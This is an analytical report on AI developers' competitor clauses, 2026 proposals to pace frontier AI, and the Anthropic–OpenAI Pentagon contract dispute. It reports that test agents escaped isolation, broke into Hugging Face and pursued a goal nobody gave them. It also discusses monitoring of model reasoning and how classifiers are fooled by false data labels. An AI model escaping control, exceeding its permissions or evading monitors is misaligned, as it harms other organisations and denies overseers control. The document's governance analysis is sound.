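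OpenAI may be about to change these rules. In July 2026, AI agents it was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 18 August, OpenAI said the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it still used the old framework to class its Astra model as the first to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes new requirements such as safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement by the end of November, so the April 2025 clause seems to be the current one.

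Anthropic's position has changed more. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) allowed it to respond to a competitor only in what it called an extreme emergency. From October 2024, it could respond if another developer was "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards, in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. That condition depends on a forecast about another developer's research, and the passage included no promise of rigorous confirmation like OpenAI's. Anthropic did promise to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and to press the US government to regulate.

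Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026. Under the revised text, as Axios quoted it, Anthropic has to delay a dangerous model only while it believes that it has "a significant lead", and the quoted words include no standard of evidence for that belief. Managers who believed a rumour about a competitor's progress could conclude in good faith that the lead was gone. Anthropic would then no longer have to delay the model, but it could still choose to, because it clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks that appropriate. Anthropic's notes on the three revisions between April and May 2026 list no change to this condition.

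In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of certain protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". It removed that line in September 2025, but the new version still describes some measures as having much less social value unless the whole field applies them. It also allows for weaker security when a model is no more capable than public models with weaker security. The security clause is probably the easiest of the clauses to apply correctly, because Google DeepMind can test public models itself and, if anyone can download a model's files, knows that nobody needs to steal them.

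Under the framework Meta released in February 2025, a model reaches the critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur "without this particular model". Read literally, this test could put two equally dangerous models from different companies below the threshold, because the scenario could occur with either one. Williams and colleagues write that it is unclear how Meta applies the test. Microsoft and Amazon measure what a model adds to existing tools, which might include rivals' models.

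The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to let companies compare their security with that of open models, but Williams and colleagues find it less clear whether companies may use the same reasoning to relax safety measures.

### Three judgements about a rival

Anthropic and OpenAI justified their clauses by arguing that relaxing their own safeguards would add little risk if a similar model was already available without such safeguards. Williams and colleagues break that argument into three steps: the rival's model has crossed a capability threshold, its safeguards are weaker, and relaxing the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. The frameworks contain no method for establishing any of these steps.

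#### Has the rival's model crossed the threshold?

Developers have trouble judging the capabilities of even their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stronger protections without having established that the model needed them. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but wrote that this was becoming harder to rule out confidently and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. OpenAI made a more serious mistake in the other direction. According to Constantin, it was not monitoring the model that attacked Hugging Face because it had underestimated what the model could do.

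These companies had full access to the models they were assessing. A company assessing a rival's model often has to rely on press releases, research papers and model cards (developers' descriptions of their models). These may exaggerate performance or report tests that the company cannot compare with its own. Overestimating the rival is the dangerous error, because the company may then relax its safeguards to match a threat that does not exist. Developers can reduce this risk by testing each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done.

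#### Are the rival's safeguards weaker?

A company may keep its safeguards secret, and using its product does not reveal everything the company did before release. Two companies can get the same effect with different techniques, so the absence of a familiar measure proves little. When a safety rule depends on what rivals do, the dangerous error is to underestimate their precautions.

Since August 2026, for example, OpenAI has required automatic checks on every token that its most capable models produce during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. The checks are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of any worrying activity. ChatGPT customers would see no sign of them, so a competitor who had missed OpenAI's announcement could easily assume that the company didn't monitor its models during training. Before August, that would have been partly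 true. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways of measuring how well their own safeguards work. This makes it hard to compare one company's safeguards with another's.

#### Would relaxing add meaningful risk?

Even a company that has judged its rival correctly has to show that its safeguards make little difference. For deliberate misuse, how much they matter depends on what attackers know and do. A terrorist may not know which model is the most dangerous and may use a famous one. Switching to the rival's model may take technical skill or equipment that he lacks. He may also get more help from two unprotected models with different strengths than from either one alone.

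The number of accidents depends on how many people use each model. Suppose weak safeguards lead to one serious case of harmful medical advice per million users, and strong safeguards to one per 10 million. A rival with weak safeguards and 10 million users then causes 10 cases, as does a company with strong safeguards and 100 million users. If the larger company relaxes its safeguards to match the rival's, it causes 100 cases, and the total rises from 20 to 110. The rival's carelessness would be a poor reason to relax them, even if the larger company had described it accurately.

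The argument is weakest for loss of control. In an example from Williams and colleagues, one model has a 1 per cent chance of escaping human control, and a second such model raises the total risk by almost another percentage point. With ten independent models, the chance that at least one escapes would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 per cent. Escaped models might also exchange code and strategies, which would make the danger greater than the sum of their separate risks.

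#### How the errors add up

Take a company that has an 80 per cent chance of being right at each step, and assume that its errors are independent. (The figure is purely illustrative.) The chance that it is right at all three is

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512,

or about half. To be 80 per cent sure of the whole argument, it would need to be about 93 per cent sure of each step.

A company that wrongly believes its rival is careful keeps its own safeguards, so that error does no harm. Safety depends on how often a company that relaxes its safeguards is right to do so, which in turn depends on how often the three conditions hold. If each holds half the time, independently of the others, 51 per cent of decisions to relax are justified. If each holds in only 20 cases out of 100, the company correctly recognises 16 of those 20 but also wrongly sees the condition in 16 of the other 80. When it finds that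 one condition holds, it is then right half the time, and when it finds that all three hold, it is right only one time in eight.

Errors may also occur together. Williams and colleagues warn that companies may overrate their own safety measures and underrate those of competitors, especially under commercial pressure. In the extreme case where the errors always coincided, all three judgements would be right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent if the errors were independent. All three would be wrong the other 20 per cent of the time, and checking one judgement against another would never expose the mistake.

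### The case for the clauses and the risk of erosion

The developers' case is strongest when a rival has released an equally dangerous model to anyone who wants it. Strict safeguards are expensive, and attackers can then avoid them by using the rival's model, so the money and staff might do more good on another problem. Williams and colleagues note that none of the frameworks explicitly mentions the fear of losing ground to competitors, but they think it may be a reason too. A company that believes it is more careful than its rivals can argue that everyone is worse off if it falls behind. A clause with published conditions also at least gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to, whereas a company without such a clause might quietly break its rules under pressure.

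The main objection is that the least careful company sets the standard for everyone. One company drops a safeguard, others follow to avoid a disadvantage, and soon nobody has it. Safeguards can also erode slowly. If ten companies each make a change that raises the total risk by 3 per cent, each can call its own contribution small, but together they raise the risk by about 34 per cent.

OpenAI included its fourth condition, that it stay more protective than the rival, to prevent a race to the bottom. That should work if companies know each other's safeguards, but it can fail if they don't. For example, two companies might each rate their own safeguards at 100, underestimate the other's by 10 points, and be content to stay 5 points above their rival. Company A believes B is at 90 and moves to 95. B believes A is at 85 and moves to 90. After three moves each, A is at 75 and B is at 70, and each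 sincerely believes it has always been the more careful one. With accurate information, neither would have moved. OpenAI's promise to share supporting information could stop this decline, but only if the information was detailed enough for the rival to correct its mistake.

A company that relaxes its safeguards may also lose public trust, and Williams and colleagues think it could face greater legal liability. It would struggle to argue in court that it could not have foreseen a danger it had already recognised and protected people against.

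No developer appears to have publicly invoked a competitor clause, and Williams and colleagues cite no case of it. OpenAI has promised to announce it if it does so, so the lack of an announcement is fairly good evidence that it has not. This is weaker evidence about companies that have made no such promise. Under a framework like Meta's, a company may have nothing to announce, because the comparison with competitors is part of the ordinary assessment of each model. Publicly, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced stricter precautions in the second half of 2026.

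### Anthropic's proposal of September 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called on the industry to slow the rate at which it improves its models. He meant that companies should take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators should confirm it, not that training should halt. In 2023 he had seen little sense in a pause, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He now thought that researchers could learn a great deal about those dangers from current models, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

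Amodei gave two reasons for the change. First, AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, which had sped up progress since about the summer. Second, in the Hugging Face attack, a group of agents had pursued a goal that nobody had given them. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

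Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step, which he described as the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

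The plan assumes that Anthropic's rivals could suffer failures like OpenAI's, and Amodei had some evidence for that, including incidents at Anthropic. It also assumes that some rivals might refuse to cooperate. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* quotes him preferring regulation because it would also cover companies that would not join voluntarily. When he published his essay, Anthropic had offered access to its systems but had not yet promised to slow down on its own.

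#### Google DeepMind and Meta

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all supported the proposal, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026) ("OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind are working together on AI safety"). Altman said that OpenAI would admit outside evaluators too. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, told reporters that the three companies had been working on a safety framework for several weeks, but gave no details.

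Hassabis's support is consistent with Google DeepMind's framework, which treats some safeguards as effective only if the whole industry adopts them. A company that believes this has good reason to favour an agreement but little reason to act first. His endorsement did not by itself require Google to give anything up, so it is weak evidence of what Google would sacrifice.

Meta was not one of the three companies in the talks that Lehane described. Its framework compares a model's danger with what would happen without that model, so a slowdown by competitors could make Meta's rules stricter. With fewer dangerous models available elsewhere, one of Meta's would be more likely to count as uniquely enabling a catastrophe. This would restrain Meta only if it applied that standard faithfully, and the other companies would have little way of checking. If they agreed to slow down without Meta, they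 would have to trust its self-assessment or accept the risk that it would catch up.

The companies also disagree about whether the law allows them to coordinate. Lawyers have warned that American competition authorities could treat an agreement to slow down as an illegal restriction of output. Amodei asked the government to consider an exemption for cooperation on safety, while Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, thought none was necessary. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse.

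### OpenAI's proposal and perplexity

On 30 November 2026 OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and these limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improved. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. For the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can reliably monitor the model. For example, a model that reveals in its written reasoning that it plans to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without mentioning it.

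Altman and Brockman suggested using perplexity, together with other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the idea to Pachocki's essay of 22 November. The score comes from the model's predictions of a text. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the N tokens that actually came next, then

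perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

If a model gives the four tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4, their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 256^(1/4) = 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would score 1, the lowest possible perplexity. The figures OpenAI published in November were below 1, so they must be on some other scale, perhaps the logarithm of perplexity. A shared standard would first have to settle details such as the scale.

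It would also need a common unit of text. Suppose one model splits a word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1/4, while another treats the word as a single token and gives it 1/16. Both models give the whole word a probability of 1/16, but the first has a perplexity of 4 and the second 16. Measuring the score per character would remove this difference, but it would not solve the problems that Pachocki conceded.

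Outsiders usually cannot measure a model's perplexity before release, because they cannot see the probabilities needed to calculate it. A company might distort its own figure, making perplexity look low to impress investors or high to stay under an agreed capability limit. It could make a capable model look weaker by choosing a test text unlike anything in its training data. Testing every model on the same text would prevent that, but the text would have to stay secret, because a company that trained on it would get a misleadingly low score. Evaluators working inside each company could run the test, which makes OpenAI's proposal depend on the kind of access that Amodei proposed in September.

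#### What OpenAI assumes and what it has paid

Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI increasingly makes serious safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Without accusing anyone of being careless, they argue that common standards are necessary because a cautious company cannot tell whether it is losing ground to others that take fewer precautions.

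They support this with OpenAI's decision in September to pause the training and evaluation of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost". In August, OpenAI had paused about two weeks of reinforcement learning and put its largest training run on hold. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet OpenAI's safety standards. Constantin reports that the new monitoring requires about 20 per cent more computing power. On a fixed number of machines, that would leave about a sixth less computing power for training.

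These are substantial sacrifices, but outsiders can learn little from them about how much OpenAI would give up for a purely precautionary slowdown. Its agents had broken into another company's systems, and it needed to repair its own security whatever its rivals did. A developer that cared only about its reputation and legal exposure might also have paused. Publishing its perplexity figures was different because no incident forced OpenAI to do it, though it may have benefited from that too.

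OpenAI's November post gives a measure and two principles but leaves the numbers to be negotiated. It does not state what perplexity a model would need to reach the first threshold, so a company can endorse the proposal without knowing whether it would have to stop next month or in three years. OpenAI had promised concrete proposals for pacing earlier that autumn, in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

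### Anthropic's delay and its proposed law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on the same day as OpenAI's proposal, went further than Amodei had in September. Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay. *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* (IANS) reports that he would extend it if he was not satisfied with the progress by January. It adds that smaller research projects were continuing and that Anthropic had postponed the general release of some advanced models.

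He also outlined a law for frontier developers with five elements: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that builds its own successors, and restrictions on models whose safeguards are inadequate for their capabilities. Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to develop the next one, except for safety work. Anthropic's trial uses a 14-day wait. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI") reports that he presented the voluntary measures as experiments and made no permanent commitment to them. Like OpenAI, he named no capability thresholds and left those to a qualified agency.

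Amodei assumes that his competitors are close behind or level. He called six weeks a substantial delay because a few months often separate the leading American companies, while Chinese models are generally 6 to 12 months behind. If the nearest rival were three months behind and did not slow down, a six-week delay would use up half of Anthropic's lead. The company's own safety policy has a related weakness, because a delay under it continues only while Anthropic has a significant lead. Unless rivals slow down too, a long enough delay would shrink the lead until the delay could end.

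He also argued against relying on voluntary action because one company that ignored the rules could endanger the public, however carefully the others behaved. On this view, a careless rival is a reason to make everyone's safeguards compulsory, whereas in a competitor clause it justifies relaxing one's own safeguards because they have become less useful. Anthropic has used both arguments, and in its 2024 policy it combined them by promising to lobby for regulation if it ever lowered its own safeguards.

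Amodei believes that companies can also influence each other for the better. He writes that many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell this to the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz liked the idea but pointed out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may say they care about the practice when they don't, which could give a rival a false impression of its importance for recruiting. Unverified claims can therefore lead a company to take more precautions as well as fewer.

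### The dispute over sincerity

Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, found that readers interpreted the September essay as anything from a marketing ploy before Anthropic's share sale to a warning that did not go nearly far enough. He took Amodei at his word, reasoning that one can find flaws in the proposal without doubting Amodei's motives. Suspicion of those motives was understandable, however. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to go public while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Investors could also take a warning that AI may soon be powerful enough to threaten the internet as a sign that AI will soon be very powerful. Karpf allowed that the concern might be genuine, but he objected to letting the industry regulate itself.

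The delay to Anthropic's next model is the best evidence against the charge of marketing. A company that wanted only publicity could have published the essay and kept to its schedule. But outsiders have only Anthropic's word that training would otherwise have begun in November. An evaluator with access to internal plans could confirm this. Even then, investors might reward a reputation for caution by more than the delay cost.

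Critics also accuse Anthropic of wanting rules that would hurt its competitors. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls the plan a case of raising rivals' costs, in which a company accepts a burden voluntarily and then asks the state to impose it on everyone else. Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere, argued that calls for stricter safety could help the leading laboratories keep their lead by letting them write the rules. The American Conservative predicted that heavy regulation would destroy new companies, because only rich, established ones could afford to comply.

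Parts of the November essay answer these critics. Amodei wants the law to apply only to frontier companies, so a small newcomer would be exempt until it caught up, although the burden would then arrive just as it became a serious competitor. He also opposes a federal law that would stop American states from setting stricter rules, and he rejects protecting companies from lawsuits because they complied with the law. A company that only wanted convenient regulation would have good reason to ask for both the federal law and the protection from lawsuits. His opposition to them does not prove that his motives are pure, but it is more likely if he means what he says than if he is only trying to hold back competitors.

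InfoCom reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump on AI, considers fears of an existential catastrophe overblown and, like Trump, argues that slowing down would let China get ahead. According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* saw the proposal as an attempt to hold China back.

The warning could be correct even if it was good for business. OpenAI, Hugging Face and METR have published accounts of the Hugging Face attack, which readers can compare instead of taking Amodei's word for what happened. But Il Foglio objects that he does not explain how he got from one attack, by agents in a test with the normal protections switched off, to his forecast that the internet could be taken over within a year. Proof that he was sincere or self-interested would neither supply the missing explanation nor show that the forecast was wrong.

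Mowshowitz, by contrast, criticised Amodei for doing too little. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz found no explanation of why Amodei thinks it can be done safely now, or how he would find out if he was wrong.

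## The dispute over OpenAI's Pentagon contract

In early 2026, while the Pentagon was deciding whether to keep using Anthropic's models or switch to OpenAI's, the two companies made competing claims about whose safeguards against misuse were stronger. Outsiders could check almost none of these claims when the Pentagon acted. OpenAI published part of its contract a day later, and Anthropic's lawsuits have since made more information public.

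### From two limits to a leaked memo

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military customers allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in one of Anthropic's lawsuits, lists these facts as undisputed.

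Amodei argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible, and that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare. On 24 February, in the week that Anthropic rewrote its safety framework, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept the Pentagon's terms. If he refused, Hegseth would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Hegseth might instead use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to compel the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential. He publicly refused the terms on 26 February. Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the Pentagon's latest wording had made "virtually no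 progress" and would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will.

That evening Altman told OpenAI's staff that he shared both of Anthropic's limits and was seeking his own Pentagon contract, according to Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*. The next morning he said on television that the Pentagon should not be threatening companies with the Defense Production Act. He added that he "mostly" trusted Anthropic, according to Bond and Brumfiel (2026), in *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use*.

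The order of the next few events affects which ones could have caused others. Emil Michael, named in the table, is the Pentagon official who negotiated with both companies.

| Date (2026) | Events |
|---|---|
| 27 February | President Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Claude. Hegseth announces the designation. OpenAI announces its contract. Amodei sends his memo to staff. |
| 28 February | OpenAI publishes part of the contract. |
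| 2 March | OpenAI announces stronger terms on surveillance. Michael completes a risk assessment of Anthropic. |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply-chain risk. |
| 4 March | Michael emails Amodei in the morning that they are "very close". Anthropic receives the designation letter. The Information publishes Amodei's memo. |
| 5 March | Amodei apologises. The Pentagon tells its departments to remove Claude within 180 days. |

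Amodei apologised for the memo's tone. He said it was out of date and did not reflect his "careful or considered views", and that Anthropic had not leaked it, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo criticizing Trump* (2026). He had written it within hours of OpenAI's announcement, before the public could read any of the contract. He knew what the Pentagon had offered Anthropic but may not have known exactly what OpenAI had obtained.

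### Claims that the published clauses can test

#### "All lawful purposes"

Amodei objected that OpenAI had let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) confirms that it had, quoting a clause with those words. (The Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War.) OpenAI answered that other clauses, existing law and its technical safeguards narrow the permission enough to protect both limits.

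If a contract permits all lawful purposes, whoever changes or interprets the law can change what the contract allows. Suppose a data broker sells the location records of millions of Americans and the government considers it legal to buy and analyse them. The contract would permit the analysis unless another clause forbids it. A contract that explicitly prohibits mass surveillance of Americans could rule out the analysis even if it is legal.

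#### Autonomous weapons

OpenAI describes its limit as "No use of OpenAI technology to direct autonomous weapons systems." The published clause is narrower. It prohibits the system from independently directing such weapons, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

In his memo, Amodei pointed out that the relevant Pentagon policy dated from the Biden administration and that Hegseth could change it alone. OpenAI replied that its contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so a later change would not loosen it. The published text only partly supports that reply. Its requirement to test autonomous systems cites a directive by date, 25 January 2023, but its clause on human control has no date. A judge might still read that clause as OpenAI does, or an unpublished term might settle the question. The published text contains no unconditional ban,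 so Amodei's narrower point stands.

#### Surveillance of Americans

The first version of OpenAI's contract prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff ‘gullible’*, critics noted that the government has often treated buying and analyzing commercial data in bulk as legal, and that intelligence agencies may process Americans' data when they collect it incidentally. OpenAI maintained that its contract explicitly excluded mass domestic surveillance from lawful use, but the clauses it published on 28 February don't plainly exclude it.

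The terms added on 2 March come much closer. They prohibit intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including through "commercially acquired" personal information. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services. Altman conceded that the rushed original deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

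Amodei's criticism therefore fit the first version better than the second. The Decoder reports that some lawyers and employees remained doubtful because words such as "intentional" and "deliberate" leave room for surveillance that the government calls incidental. For example, an analyst searching a purchased database for foreign agents might learn a great deal about the Americans in it without intending to monitor them.

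#### Whether Altman misled people about the limits

Amodei called much of OpenAI's messaging "straight up lies" and accused Altman of supporting Anthropic's limits in public while signing a contract that undermined them. The clauses show that OpenAI accepted weaker wording than Anthropic had demanded. But Altman had told his staff the day before that he would ask for a contract covering any use except those "unlawful or unsuited to cloud deployments", which is close to what he signed. A reader who knew only that he "shared" Anthropic's limits could have expected stronger limits in the contract, but the difference is not enough to show that he lied.

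### Claims that depend on unpublished terms and safeguards

#### The safety layer

OpenAI relies heavily on safeguards that it calls its safety stack and Amodei called a safety layer. The Pentagon uses the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs and can update classifiers, which are programs that look for prohibited uses. OpenAI employees with security clearances also follow the work. The company says this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits.

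Amodei estimated that such safeguards are about 20 per cent real, partly because a model cannot tell where its data came from. He added that jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to do what it should refuse, are often as easy as giving it false information about the data. For instance, an analyst could label American records as foreign. A classifier given only the same label would be just as easy to fool.

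He did not define the 20 per cent, and its importance depends on what it measures. Suppose, for illustration, that a classifier recognises each prohibited request with a probability of 20 per cent, independently of the others. It would be nearly useless for blocking requests, since someone who tried twice would have a 96 per cent chance of getting through at least once. It could still work well for detecting mass surveillance, which takes many requests, because the chance that 20 of them would all go unnoticed is 0.8²⁰, or about 1 per cent. But if one false label fools the classifier every time, making more requests does not raise the chance of detection, and Amodei described this kind of failure. Much would then depend on whether OpenAI's cleared staff can find out where the data really came from, and whether they can stop the work if they object.

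On the day the memo leaked, Connie LaRossa, who leads US national security policy at OpenAI, said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated". The two sides had set aside three months to settle technical mechanisms and particular uses. Amodei's numerical estimate of the safeguards and OpenAI's statement that it was "confident" in them were both made before the terms were final, and neither claim has been verified.

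In the memo, Amodei also harshly criticised a classifier that Palantir, a defence contractor, had offered to both companies. He thought Palantir was selling a way to placate unhappy employees. Someone with knowledge of OpenAI's plans said the company was not working with Palantir on its Pentagon business. If that is right, the faults of Palantir's product are not evidence against OpenAI's product.

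#### Cloud-only use

OpenAI says its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons because such a weapon would need the model on board, and the contract covers only cloud deployment. This argument is reasonable for a drone that has to keep working when an enemy jams its signal, but less convincing for a weapon with a reliable connection, which could in principle take instructions from a model on a distant server. The clause on human control and the safety stack would then have to prevent that use.

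#### OpenAI's claims about Anthropic

OpenAI also made claims about its rivals. It wrote that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified use, "including Anthropic's", and that other laboratories had reduced their technical safeguards and relied mainly on usage policies. Later on the same page, it qualified the comparison with "Based on what we know".

Evidence from the lawsuit partly supports OpenAI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot technically enforce its usage policy on the Pentagon and cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude. In the version for national security customers, a monitor records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't intervene, unlike safeguards in the commercial version. However, Anthropic's policy prohibited both uses outright, and the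 company had trained the model itself to behave safely. Anthropic's prohibitions were stronger, but OpenAI claimed to have better means of enforcement, so the comparison depends largely on whether OpenAI's safety stack works.

#### The deleted phrase

Amodei told his staff that near the end of the talks the Pentagon had offered to accept Anthropic's terms if Anthropic deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". He found this very suspicious because the phrase described exactly the use that worried Anthropic most. The Pentagon's general answer was that it did not intend to conduct mass surveillance and that the law already forbade it. The successive drafts would show whether the Pentagon asked for the deletion. Amodei and Michael exchanged draft wording by email, and their emails are part of the court record.

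Days later, the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's clause on commercially acquired data. This weakens the inference that the Pentagon would never limit the use of such data. But OpenAI's clause prohibits deliberate tracking or monitoring, and Anthropic's phrase may have covered a broader kind of analysis. The Pentagon may also have become more flexible after the public criticism.

### Claims about motive

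OpenAI's public conduct does not fit Amodei's accusation that Altman wanted to help the administration punish Anthropic by undercutting public support for the company. OpenAI said that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk, asked the Pentagon to offer every laboratory the same terms, and, according to LaRossa, worked to have the designation removed. These steps required little sacrifice, and OpenAI had its own reason to object, since the Pentagon could one day apply the same label to it. OpenAI's contract did make Anthropic easier to replace, though that does not establish what Altman intended. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's terms, but Grok was not seen as a full substitute for Claude.

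Amodei also told staff that the administration disliked Anthropic because it had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise". Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife reportedly gave $25 million to a political committee supporting Trump. Anyone can check whether such a donation was made, but not whether it influenced the Pentagon. The California court later concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. This supports Amodei's broader suspicion that Anthropic was punished for what it said, but not his claim about donations.

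The memo made a third claim about motive, that OpenAI cared about placating its employees while Anthropic cared about preventing abuses, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Slams Sam Altman For 'Straight-Up Lies' In Pentagon Deal*. OpenAI's stated reasons were that the armed forces needed good AI and that it wanted to calm the conflict. All of these motives could be true. Altman did have employees to satisfy, since some had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Amodei nevertheless described OpenAI's staff as "sort of a gullible bunch", which lost him sympathy among people who had been on his side.

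Altman replied indirectly on 5 March, saying it is "bad for society" when companies abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. If he meant Anthropic, the evidence is against him. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier, and in his apology he promised to keep supplying it with Claude at nominal cost for as long as needed.

### Whether the leak caused the designation

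Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic's Amodei grows up on the job*, cites unnamed people who said that the White House had been looking for a way to calm the dispute until the memo appeared. They said the memo infuriated the administration and encouraged it to carry out its threat. The dates contradict this last claim, because Hegseth had announced the designation on 27 February and signed the formal determination on 3 March, the day before The Information published the memo. Anthropic's employees already had the memo, so an official might have seen a copy earlier, but the California court found nothing in the record to suggest this.

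The memo could still have affected what came afterwards. On the morning of 4 March, Michael thought a deal was close. Soon after Amodei's apology, Michael announced that there was no active negotiation. The memo leaked between those two statements, but in the same period the designation letter was delivered and Anthropic announced that it would go to court. Timing alone cannot show which of these events ended the talks, or whether there would have been a contract without them. Peers, in *Anthropic CEO’s Candid Comments Imperil Chances of a Compromise*, predicted that the memo would do damage, but that is not evidence that it did.

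Two weeks later, Michael cited the leaked memo in a court declaration defending the designation. The memo could explain why the Pentagon continued to distrust Anthropic, but it could have been a reason for the original decision only if someone in the government had read it beforehand.

### Staff, customers and investors

Most of the recorded reactions began before the memo leaked. Employees of OpenAI and Google signed their letter on 26 February. Under Trump's order, the personnel office blocked access to Claude on 27 February, and the Treasury and the Department of Veterans Affairs had acted by 3 March. OpenAI revised its contract on 2 March, also before the leak, after criticism from its own employees and the public.

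Consumers reacted to OpenAI's contract within days. People uninstalled ChatGPT at nearly four times the previous rate (a rise of almost 300 per cent), and Claude was for a while the most downloaded app in the United States, according to Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?*. The share of users who left cannot be worked out from this increase without knowing the usual number of uninstalls. Anthropic's revenue run rate was about $19 billion in early March, up from $14 billion a few weeks earlier. App downloads prompted by the dispute cannot explain much of that growth, because about 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came from businesses.

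More than a hundred business customers asked Anthropic what the government's actions meant for them. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full restrictions could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, though as a plaintiff it had good reason to emphasise the harm. A preliminary injunction on 26 March kept most of the restrictions from taking full effect.

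Investors mainly tried to end the conflict. Amodei spoke to Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, and the investment firms Lightspeed and Iconiq looked for solutions, partly through contacts in the administration. One person briefed on the matter told Reuters that the conflict was "an ego and diplomacy problem". None of these reports describes an investor selling or withdrawing money because of a claim in the memo.

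### What the courts decided

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. Anthropic (2026) told the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, that it did not receive one determination, dated 3 March, until 19 March. By then it had already sued.

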